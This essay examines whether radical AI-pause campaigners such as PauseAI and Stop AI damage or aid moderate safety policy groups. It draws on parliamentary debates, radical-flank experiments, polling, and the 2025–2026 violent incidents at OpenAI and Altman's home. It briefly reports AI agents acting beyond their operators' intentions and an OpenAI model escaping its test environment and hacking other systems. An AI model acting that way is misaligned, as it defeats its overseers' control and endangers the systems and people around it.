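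Nearly all this support comes from people outside the government. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with the industry or its allies over roughly the period of the campaign, and about one with ControlAI. Policy groups depend on ministers and senior civil servants, but the briefing record contains almost no evidence about how these officials react.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

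In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban (Hansard, 2026). He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech. Eleven peers spoke between him and the minister, and none ridiculed him. Baroness Bennett, a Green, began from "some scepticism" and called much of the talk about human-level AI hype. Baroness Kidron was at least as worried about Britain's dependence on American companies.

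Baroness Cass told the committee she could skip some of her quotations because peers had already heard them. Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Ritchie all cited the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and Ritchie mentioned helpful briefings from ControlAI. Some of the speakers may have worked from similar briefing papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if twelve people had been persuaded separately.

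On 29 January peers debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, the kind of maximal demand that critics expect to discredit its backers. Hansard records ten speakers before the minister. About half supported a moratorium. The doubters mostly objected that it would not work:

- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would not agree to one.
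- Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, judged that nobody could enforce it.
- Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would fail, and preferred measured regulation in cooperation with other countries.
- Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get there first if the West tied its own hands. He still called a 10 per cent risk "pretty significant".

Lord Stevenson came closest to dismissing the idea. He wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because people are naturally inclined to inquire and discover.

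Two of the doubters used the debate to ask for moderate rules. Tarassenko wanted the government to consider forcing companies to open their models to the institute for testing, and Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were doing. In that debate, at least, a demand for a halt did not make peers reject smaller proposals. However, peers choose which debates to attend, so those who think the subject is silly may have stayed away.

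Ministers have to attend these debates, so self-selection affects their answers less. Lord Leong told Fairfax that a recent warning from the head of MI5 about uncontrolled AI "was not regarding panic or science fiction scenarios". He treated loss of control as a matter of national security but did not describe superintelligence as an extinction threat, although Fairfax had asked him to. Baroness Lloyd, who answered the second debate, mentioned neither extinction nor a moratorium. She described the AI Security Institute's work on systems that might evade human control and declined to speculate about legislation. A few days later, according to Hansard, Leong told the peer Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign, that some experts expect AI to exceed human abilities by 2030.

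The minister gave a similar answer in another exchange, published by Westminster Brief, calling the limits of human control one of "the most pertinent questions" for anyone thinking about superintelligence. British ministers seem willing to discuss the danger at length so long as they can call it a problem of control or security.

### The Burnham government

Burnham took office in July 2026. On 7 September his minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AI agents had taken serious actions beyond what their operators intended. Narayan's statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), mentions incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. When the 70 legislators wrote to Burnham four days later, the government held that Sobel's bill was not the right approach.

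Narayan then gave an unusual reason for not legislating. He said at the Labour conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument is weak, but in making it he accepted that a ban on superintelligence would be sensible, when he could have dismissed the idea as science fiction.

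In writing, the government was more guarded. Lord Goldsmith asked what discussions it was having with other countries about superintelligence. In reply, Lord Wood acknowledged "serious risks" from AI and repeated that existing regulators should deal with most systems where people use them, but he did not use the word "superintelligence" (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan (2026) assured a committee chairman, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

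Burnham went further on 30 November in an answer to MPs, which Byrne (2026) published in full in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham said humans had to remain in control and offered four principles as a basis for talks during Britain's G20 presidency: control at every level, transparency from developers, independent checks on how they manage risk, and AI for good. He also said he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest that all was "doom".

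The governance side has been asking for transparency and independent checks since 2023. Burnham set them out nine days after about 1,000 people rallied in London over the risk of extinction, so the rally did not stop him listening to experts. He said the change came from the institute, conversations with other leaders and the AI companies, where some people had told him intervention was needed.

The institute has an unusually strong reputation. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. A small think tank without that reputation might have suffered more from association with a march. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham arrived there, and nobody can say how much its work helped him.

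### Brussels

European legislators answered the Future of Life Institute's pause letter within a month. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, including its lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, published their own letter. They disagreed with some of the institute's more alarmist statements but shared its central message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised to write rules for such systems into the Act and asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to call a summit.

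Critics and campaigners can both cite this letter in support. The legislators found the language excessive, as Leicht would predict, but they responded by promising more regulation. Nothing in their letter suggests they thought less of anyone else who wanted safety rules.

Margrethe Vestager, who then led the Commission's digital policy, told the BBC in June 2023 that the likelihood of extinction was probably quite small and that discrimination was a more pressing concern. Three months later von der Leyen, her superior, read the extinction statement aloud in her annual address to the Parliament. In the same speech she proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments on climate change, and offered European AI start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers. Like Sunak, she treated the statement as a reason to seek expert advice and saw no conflict between it and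 building the industry.

The EU later expressed part of this fear as "loss of control", a technical term that companies' compliance officers can work with, unlike "extinction". The code of practice it published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

PauseAI's conference at the Parliament came closest to testing how officials in Brussels react to activists themselves. Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Her answer contradicts the idea that activists repel every official they meet, but the selection problem is even worse here than in London. The eight members who came were about 1 per cent of the Parliament, the organisers reported her remarks, and she may just have been polite to her hosts in saying that she agreed but could not yet act.

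### Washington

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's article, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about its prediction that everyone on Earth would die. People in the briefing room laughed, and Jean-Pierre joked about the reporter's delivery before she turned to what the administration was already doing on AI. Few incidents support critics of pause activism so directly. But five weeks later the White House invited the heads of four AI companies to discuss the technology's risks, so any harm the article did to the subject's credibility was brief.

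Senators had trouble grasping the warning even when they took it seriously. At a hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. This fits Alfour's view that most legislators have never properly heard the case, and suggests that a cautious hint at extinction can be missed.

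People who have briefed congressional staff mostly describe a friendly reception. Akash Wasil, who held 50 to 70 such meetings in May and June 2023, wrote that most staffers were open to the subject. Nate Soares has said much the same about his visits that summer. According to lgonza, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress (3 per cent) and staff in more than 90 offices (perhaps a sixth) over about nine months, with little more than one full-time person on the work. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers across the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany.

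These accounts suffer from the same selection as the British ones, and politeness distorts them further. Congressional aides have to listen to visitors as part of their job, and they will usually be polite even to a visitor they think is mad. The evidence from members' public behaviour is less favourable, and includes Valerie Foushee's remark about science fiction and the silence of Congress on Soares's book. A member who agrees in private but stays silent in public may fear the reaction of colleagues, donors or voters, and any of these fears would make extinction a politically risky subject even if the member trusted the advocates.

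The Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group, set out to say such things openly in Congress. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers to get a government permit for the most powerful systems and allowed officials to halt a dangerous one in an emergency. The group closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. That spring its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and argued that AI safety funders were spending far too much on research and too little on advocacy.

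Congress never adopted the centre's bill, which critics of blunt advocacy could cite, but it passed no comprehensive AI safety law from gentler groups in those years either. Donors decided whether the centre survived. If some of them shared Leicht's fear for the field's reputation, the belief that blunt advocacy damages credibility helped to close the centre, whether or not officials ever shared that belief.

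Some American legislators now raise the danger without prompting. According to lgonza, Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI began its work. In September 2025 Blumenthal joined Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, in sponsoring a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing for dangers including loss of control. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by 8 September 2026 legislators in Washington and London were seeking bans on superintelligence.

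Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill on 23 September that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares that sentence with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

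Sponsoring such a bill takes more commitment than signing a statement or sitting through a briefing. But Sanders had attacked large corporations for decades before he turned to AI, so a ban on what the richest technology companies are trying to build suits his politics. Hawley is stronger evidence that the fear has spread beyond one political camp, although his bill proposed tests rather than a halt.

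## Research on whether radical campaigners hurt or help moderate ones

Meetings and speeches cannot show whether policy groups would have fared better without the pause campaigners. Experiments give better evidence, and researchers have run them on other movements, mostly climate and animal rights. The sociologist Herbert Haines began research on this question with a study of the American civil rights movement. He coined the term "radical flank effect" for the ways radicals harm or help a movement's moderate groups.

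Haines writes in *Radical Flank Effects* that a group's radicalism depends on how legitimate outsiders find its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. PauseAI may therefore seem radical to a senator but ordinary to a student. Its objective is far from current policy and its warnings of extinction are stark, but its marches and emails are lawful and familiar tactics.

### Contrast and association

A radical group can help a moderate one by making its proposals look mild, as pause campaigners hope their demand will do for safety tests. It can also hurt the moderate group if people who dislike the radicals assume that everyone worried about AI is the same, as Leicht fears. Both can happen at once, to different people, so the overall effect depends partly on how many people can tell the groups apart.

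Suppose a think tank is asking congressional aides to support a testing rule when a radical group holds a protest. To use invented numbers, approval of the think tank rises by 5 points among aides who know the groups are separate and falls by 10 among those who cannot tell them apart. If *s* is the share who can tell them apart, the overall change in points is 5*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 15*s* − 10.

| Aides who can tell the groups apart (invented) | Change in the think tank's approval (invented) |
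|---|---|
| 90% | +3.5 points |
| 67% | About 0 |
| 50% | −2.5 points |
| 20% | −7 points |

The protest helps the think tank only if more than two-thirds of the aides can tell the groups apart, because association is twice as strong as contrast in this example. If the two were equally strong, the threshold would be half. Opponents who call everyone a doomer are trying to lower the share of people who can tell the groups apart, while a policy group that publicly distances itself from a protest is trying to raise it.

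### Disruptive and violent tactics

Haines studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, reports that he found white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as radical Black organisations became active, and that the expected "white backlash" did not appear. Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's organisation among the radical ones, which shows how much the label depends on the audience.

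Donation records cannot show what caused the increase. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that radicals may turn to drastic tactics because a moderate group is already winning the public's attention.

Experiments avoid this problem, and some of the results count against radical tactics. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters blocked highways or vandalised property. They thought such actions immoral, felt less connected to the movement and identified with it less.

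People who warn against AI protests could cite this result, but it concerns the reputation of the protesting movement, and the experiments did not ask about a separate moderate group. James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, also objects that the experiments showed every participant a protest, while in real life a disruptive protest reaches far more people than a quiet one. A disruptive protest could therefore put off a larger share of its audience and still win more supporters overall. Ozden is not a neutral critic, since he founded Social Change Lab and used to work with Extinction Rebellion, but his objection is sound.

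*The activist's dilemma* had three authors, two of whom then worked with Brent Simpson to study how a radical group affects a moderate one in the same movement. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers independently varied the first group's tactics (peaceful or radical) and its agenda (moderate or radical). The second group was always moderate, and every participant read the same description of it.

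The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. In its radical version, activists blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The second, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. Its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. When one group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose slightly, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from about 69 to 73 on a hundred-point scale in the second. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly in both experiments.

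*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect after a real protest. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

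Social Change Lab's own account of the survey gives several reasons for caution. Support for climate policies probably rose because a United Nations climate summit was under way that week. The rise was no larger, and if anything slightly smaller, among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Asking about both groups in one survey may also have increased the contrast between them. Three of the study's four authors have worked at Social Change Lab, whose funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which backs disruptive protest.

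In most later experiments, any loss of support was limited to the radicals. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. In a British study of 485 people, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In an American study of 455, it instead lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement.

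*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports the most realistic of the newer tests, which used real press coverage, including pictures. Researchers randomly selected 100 mainstream news articles about disruptive British protests, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not, and found that the articles made the environment a more prominent issue for readers. Journalists often frame a protest in ways its organisers would hate, so real coverage is a harder test than a neutral description.

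Social Change Lab also credits an unpopular group, Insulate Britain, with changing policy. Its members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at the lab, told Transformer that the public disliked the tactic but it drew much more attention to insulation. More moderate groups then made progress, and real policy changes followed, although Insulate Britain itself said its direct action had failed. This is one case without a comparison, and rising energy bills also gave ministers a reason to think about insulation at the time.

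Rogers thinks violence is different and can bring down a whole movement. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues did not support this, since radicals who threw stones still helped the moderates. But the researchers introduced the two groups separately, by name, a few minutes apart. By contrast, after a real crime, such as the attack on Sam Altman's home, most people hear about the attacker and a vague cause.

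### A radical demand made by lawful means

Few of these results apply directly to PauseAI, because its protests are lawful. The results fit Stop AI better. The closest match to PauseAI is a group in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues that held peaceful marches and teach-ins for a drastic goal. In the animal rights study, the group wanted to end all human consumption of animals, and in the climate study it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The table gives average support for the moderate group in each version of the experiments.

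| Other group's tactics | Other group's agenda | Support for animal rights moderates (7-point scale) | Support for climate moderates (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| **Peaceful** | **Radical** | **5.12** | **70.2** |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the tactics were peaceful, a radical agenda was associated with slightly higher support for the moderates, but in each experiment as a whole the agenda's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Radical tactics had a clear effect. If AI works the same way, PauseAI's demand for a worldwide halt doesn't harm policy groups or help them much. That would count against both the campaigners who expect the demand to make safety tests look like the middle ground and the critics who expect it to damage everyone's credibility.

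In the animal rights experiment, having a radical agenda lowered average support for the group from 4.46 to 2.53, a much bigger drop than radical tactics caused. PauseAI may therefore lose a good deal of its own support by asking for a halt, without reducing support for think tanks.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public cares more about a group's tactics than its goals because actions are tangible, while groups word their goals carefully. Officials may weigh tactics and goals differently. A legislator's aide reads proposals as part of the job and may never see a protest, so how much a group demands could matter more in a congressional office than in an online survey.

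The experiments also did not test rhetoric, the third item on Haines's list. Simpson and colleagues varied what a group did and what it wanted, but no version of either group warned that everyone would die. Yet that warning would try the patience of Jack Clark's imaginary policymaker more than any demand for a halt would. How such a prediction affects moderate groups in the same movement is still unknown.

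### From the public to officials

These studies looked at ordinary people, except for Haines's, which looked at donors. Simpson and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Wouters and Walgrave on how protest persuades political representatives. It examines the protesters' own influence, so it does not test how they affect a moderate group lobbying the same politicians. The closest evidence from AI policy is lgonza's evaluation of ControlAI's meetings, which had no comparison group.

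Officials meet lobbyists all week, so they are probably good at telling apart groups they know. An aide who has worked with a think tank on three bills will not confuse it with PauseAI. But many offices have no such history with AI safety groups, and the field's opponents work hard to present it as a single network. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents persuade people that two factions are really one, the benefit to moderates should shrink and might turn into harm. Their climate data also showed a sign that participants associated the two factions. After the researchers controlled for participants' belief that other people approved of the moderates, radical tactics slightly reduced support for the moderates.

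Their design also made a contrast effect more likely, as they acknowledge, because participants read about the moderate group straight after the radical one. An official who meets a think tank three months after seeing a protest may remember only a vague impression that AI safety people are odd.

Friends of the Earth also had the advantage of being well known. Half of the British public already supported it before the protests, so people could compare the radicals with a moderate group they knew. AI policy groups lack this advantage, since few voters could name an AI safety think tank. Social Change Lab says its result may hold best for large movements, such as the climate movement, where radicals and moderates are much easier to tell apart.

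The lab's researchers have also studied AI campaigning. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small civil society response split between people fighting present harms and people trying to prevent extinction. The researchers concluded that most advocacy had been "insider-focused" and cut off from the public's energy. They thought social movements might be well suited to a fast and unpredictable technology, because movements can press companies and governments for the caution the public wants.

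The report did not measure a radical flank effect, but the split it describes is relevant to Leicht's worry because it puts PauseAI and the cautious think tanks on the same side. An official who sorts groups by what they fear, rather than by how they behave, will group PauseAI's marchers with the think tanks' experts.

### How people respond to warnings of extinction

Several researchers have tested whether talk of extinction persuades the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also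 did well. Messages about extinction came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the test did not examine them. It also only ranked the messages, so one that came last of six could still influence people. The result was not quite as uniform as the abstract suggests, since extinction came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

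Social Change Lab used a different design in Britain and got a similar result. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm reportedly scored 100 and job losses 58, human extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured some behaviour as well as opinion. The harms that frighten people may also differ from those that make them act. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that, in new research by the lab, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

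Both results leave room for campaigners to talk about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. One argument for safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and Engagious tested the sequence as a whole, so the result cannot show how much the ending contributed. It does suggest that audiences will listen to warnings of catastrophe after hearing about more familiar problems.

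*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after they read a story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, and stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did. Extinction is hard to present through an identifiable victim because it would have eight billion victims and has not happened.

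Events can overturn results like these. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 that AI could end humanity "stirred countless members of Congress" to call for new rules, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive and others had been giving Axios similar warnings for years, and Axios attributed the difference in response to tone and timing. The weakest message in the 2025 tests dominated the national conversation a year later, when an insider delivered it after reports of AI agents out of control.

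Trippenbach and colleagues tested which message would get voters to act, which is different from testing credibility. A policy group needs to know whether a message would make a senator stop taking its calls. ControlAI's meetings suggest that a warning that draws few people to a protest can still hold a legislator's attention for half an hour. A warning could also do well with voters but strike a senator as hysterical.

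### Whether fear of losing control fell by half

Advocates who want to talk less about extinction say that the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit where Trippenbach and Scala work, found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, even as warnings multiplied. If true, this would suggest that the warnings had failed or backfired.

The claim of a two-year fall does not fit Seismic's other work. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, and Trippenbach and colleagues date its fieldwork to June 2025. A single round of interviews cannot measure a change over two years, so the earlier figure would have to come from another poll, possibly with a different question. Four months after *On the Razor's Edge* appeared, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control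 was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent in various polls. A collapse would have supported their argument against extinction messages, so they had good reason to mention one.

A difference in wording or counting could easily produce such a gap. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* surveyed 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025 and found that 31 per cent were extremely concerned about losing human oversight, 27 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. A writer could accurately report that 31, 58 or 85 per cent of Americans were worried. Comparing the "very or extremely" figure from one year with the "extremely" figure from the next would make concern appear to nearly halve even if nobody had changed their mind.

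Surveys that repeat the same question show no collapse in general unease about AI. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 52 per cent in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). It was 52 per cent again in 2026, as TechSpot reports. The big rise came before these surveys, from 38 per cent in December 2022 to the 52 per cent recorded in 2023. Pew's question covers everything from chatbots to job losses, so fear of losing control could have fallen while other worries grew. But the figure of 36 per cent is too doubtful to use as evidence that extinction warnings backfired.

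### Support for a pause and trust in those who demand it

Campaigners often say that the public is already on their side. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause on human-level AI is "broadly popular" with Americans. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal from Social Change Lab, also states that majorities back pauses on risky AI research. Both claims come from interested parties, but polls since 2023 have found similar support. In April 2023, YouGov found that support for a pause stayed fairly strong when the question was worded differently.

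Much of the recent polling asks about measures milder than a pause. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In Britain, 72 per cent of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. A think tank could quote either figure in support of compulsory testing, but people who accept slower development for the sake of safety rules do not necessarily support a pause.

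This support was also shallow, at least until the autumn of 2026. In Seismic's five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Politicians notice when voters won't act on an opinion, and only about 300 people joined PauseAI's London march in February 2026, even though a majority sympathized with its position.

None of these polls measured trust in PauseAI, ControlAI or the policy institutes, and trust in advocates can change independently of support for their policies. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics made people think worse of the group that used them, but did not reduce support for climate policy or willingness to eat less meat. In the Just Stop Oil survey, growing awareness of the protesters was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policy. A congresswoman could likewise tell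 pollsters that she favours a pause but refuse to meet the people marching for one, or trust a think tank's experts but vote against their bill.

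## Violent incidents in 2025 and 2026 and who was blamed for them

If other people's actions damage the credibility of lawful campaigners and policy groups, the damage should be easiest to see after violence. Two incidents at OpenAI in San Francisco, less than five months apart, come closest to testing this. The first involved a co-founder of Stop AI, and the man charged over the second had posted on PauseAI's public server.

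### The lockdown of November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. According to a message on the company's internal chat, a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Shortly before 11 a.m., police had received a call about a man allegedly making threats near the offices, and according to a recording of police radio, he might have bought weapons. A security team member later told staff there was no sign of an active threat. Jacobine (2025) copied WIRED's report of these events to an EA discussion board, along with statements from two campaign groups, under the title *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*.

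Stop AI named the man as Sam Kirchner. It said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also said his remarks renouncing nonviolence made the victim fear he might get a weapon. The group expelled him, told the police and warned security staff at the big AI companies, though it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner then disappeared, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing.

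Stop AI, the most radical campaign group, had raised the alarm about its own co-founder, Kirchner. But it ended its public statement by promising him, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One forum commenter found this badly inappropriate when hundreds of people were afraid he might attack them. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, described a mental health crisis and wrote that Kirchner had feared AI would kill his sister within one to three years. Ellen wanted people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027, which is much the same complaint that the group's opponents make about extinction talk.

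PauseAI US responded by explaining how it keeps its protests peaceful. Volunteers sign an agreement to avoid violence and obey the law. Organisers check the signs and turn away any whose words or pictures might suggest violence, such as blood, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement. The group said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, but acknowledged organising a protest with Kirchner in February 2024, when he was using the name "No AGI". Stop AI also forbids violence but accepts lawbreaking, so describing both groups only as "nonviolent" leaves out the main difference between them.

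### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. It started a small fire on a metal gate, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Guards said he had hit the glass doors with a chair and told them he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the document called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

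PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the attacker had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. PauseAI said he had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. In December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, which PauseAI calls its standard procedure, but stopped when the group realised investigators might need them.

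Moreno-Gama had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes. Both groups had therefore enforced their rules on violence, but forum moderators can do little about someone who has stopped posting.

Moreno-Gama faces separate federal and state cases. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm. In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday reported. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and that they thought she might have helped him.

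On 8 July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not then seeking it. His public defender said he was experiencing acute psychosis during the attack.

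Two shootings that month were easy to confuse with this case. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's home. Transformer reported that they had no known connection to Moreno-Gama and that police released them while the investigation continued. A few days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who backed a local data centre. Gibson said he found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers".

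### Who blamed whom

Altman at first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him that he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. He wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Fortune (2026) reported that Altman's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said such ideas "do have consequences". According to the NonZero Newsletter, Lehane also complained that "the Doomers" have a dark view of humanity. The newsletter put some of the blame on Silicon Valley.

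Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) took "doomers" to mean an influential community that researches and warns about extreme risks from AI. If Krishnan meant the same, he was blaming much of the AI safety field for the attack. In another post, he called the attack the "logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

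Krishnan's posts are the clearest case of an official spreading blame from a violent suspect to people who had done nothing violent. They are weaker evidence that the attack changed an official's mind. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, a16z, which was campaigning against safety groups long before April 2026. Fortune's headline for Lozano and Oyekanmi's story also used the label, calling the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Opponents apply the same word to researchers who write testing rules.

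The investor Garry Tan made the broadest accusation in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. He called the violence "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology" and blamed the writers who predicted extinction, the donors who funded them and the newspapers that gave them space. He also blamed politicians who hold hearings on extinction, arguing that they give the fringe "institutional credibility". Anyone who accepted this would have a reason to exclude policy groups from those hearings, including groups that had no contact with protesters.

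Tan's case depends on grouping together people who had little in common. He attributes the Indianapolis shooting to the same ideology, although police had given no motive and many opponents of data centres object to noise and higher electricity bills. He calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member with six "community roles", while PauseAI says he had none. Both statements may be true, because a role on Discord can be just a label on a user's account. Tan also claims that the movement objects to violence only because it would not work. But Zvi, a prominent writer on AI safety, had said in his post *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked.

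Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who writes *AI Panic*, was more careful, telling Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but does raise "the stakes about doom". In her view, such talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She said the warning signs had been visible since the November lockdown.

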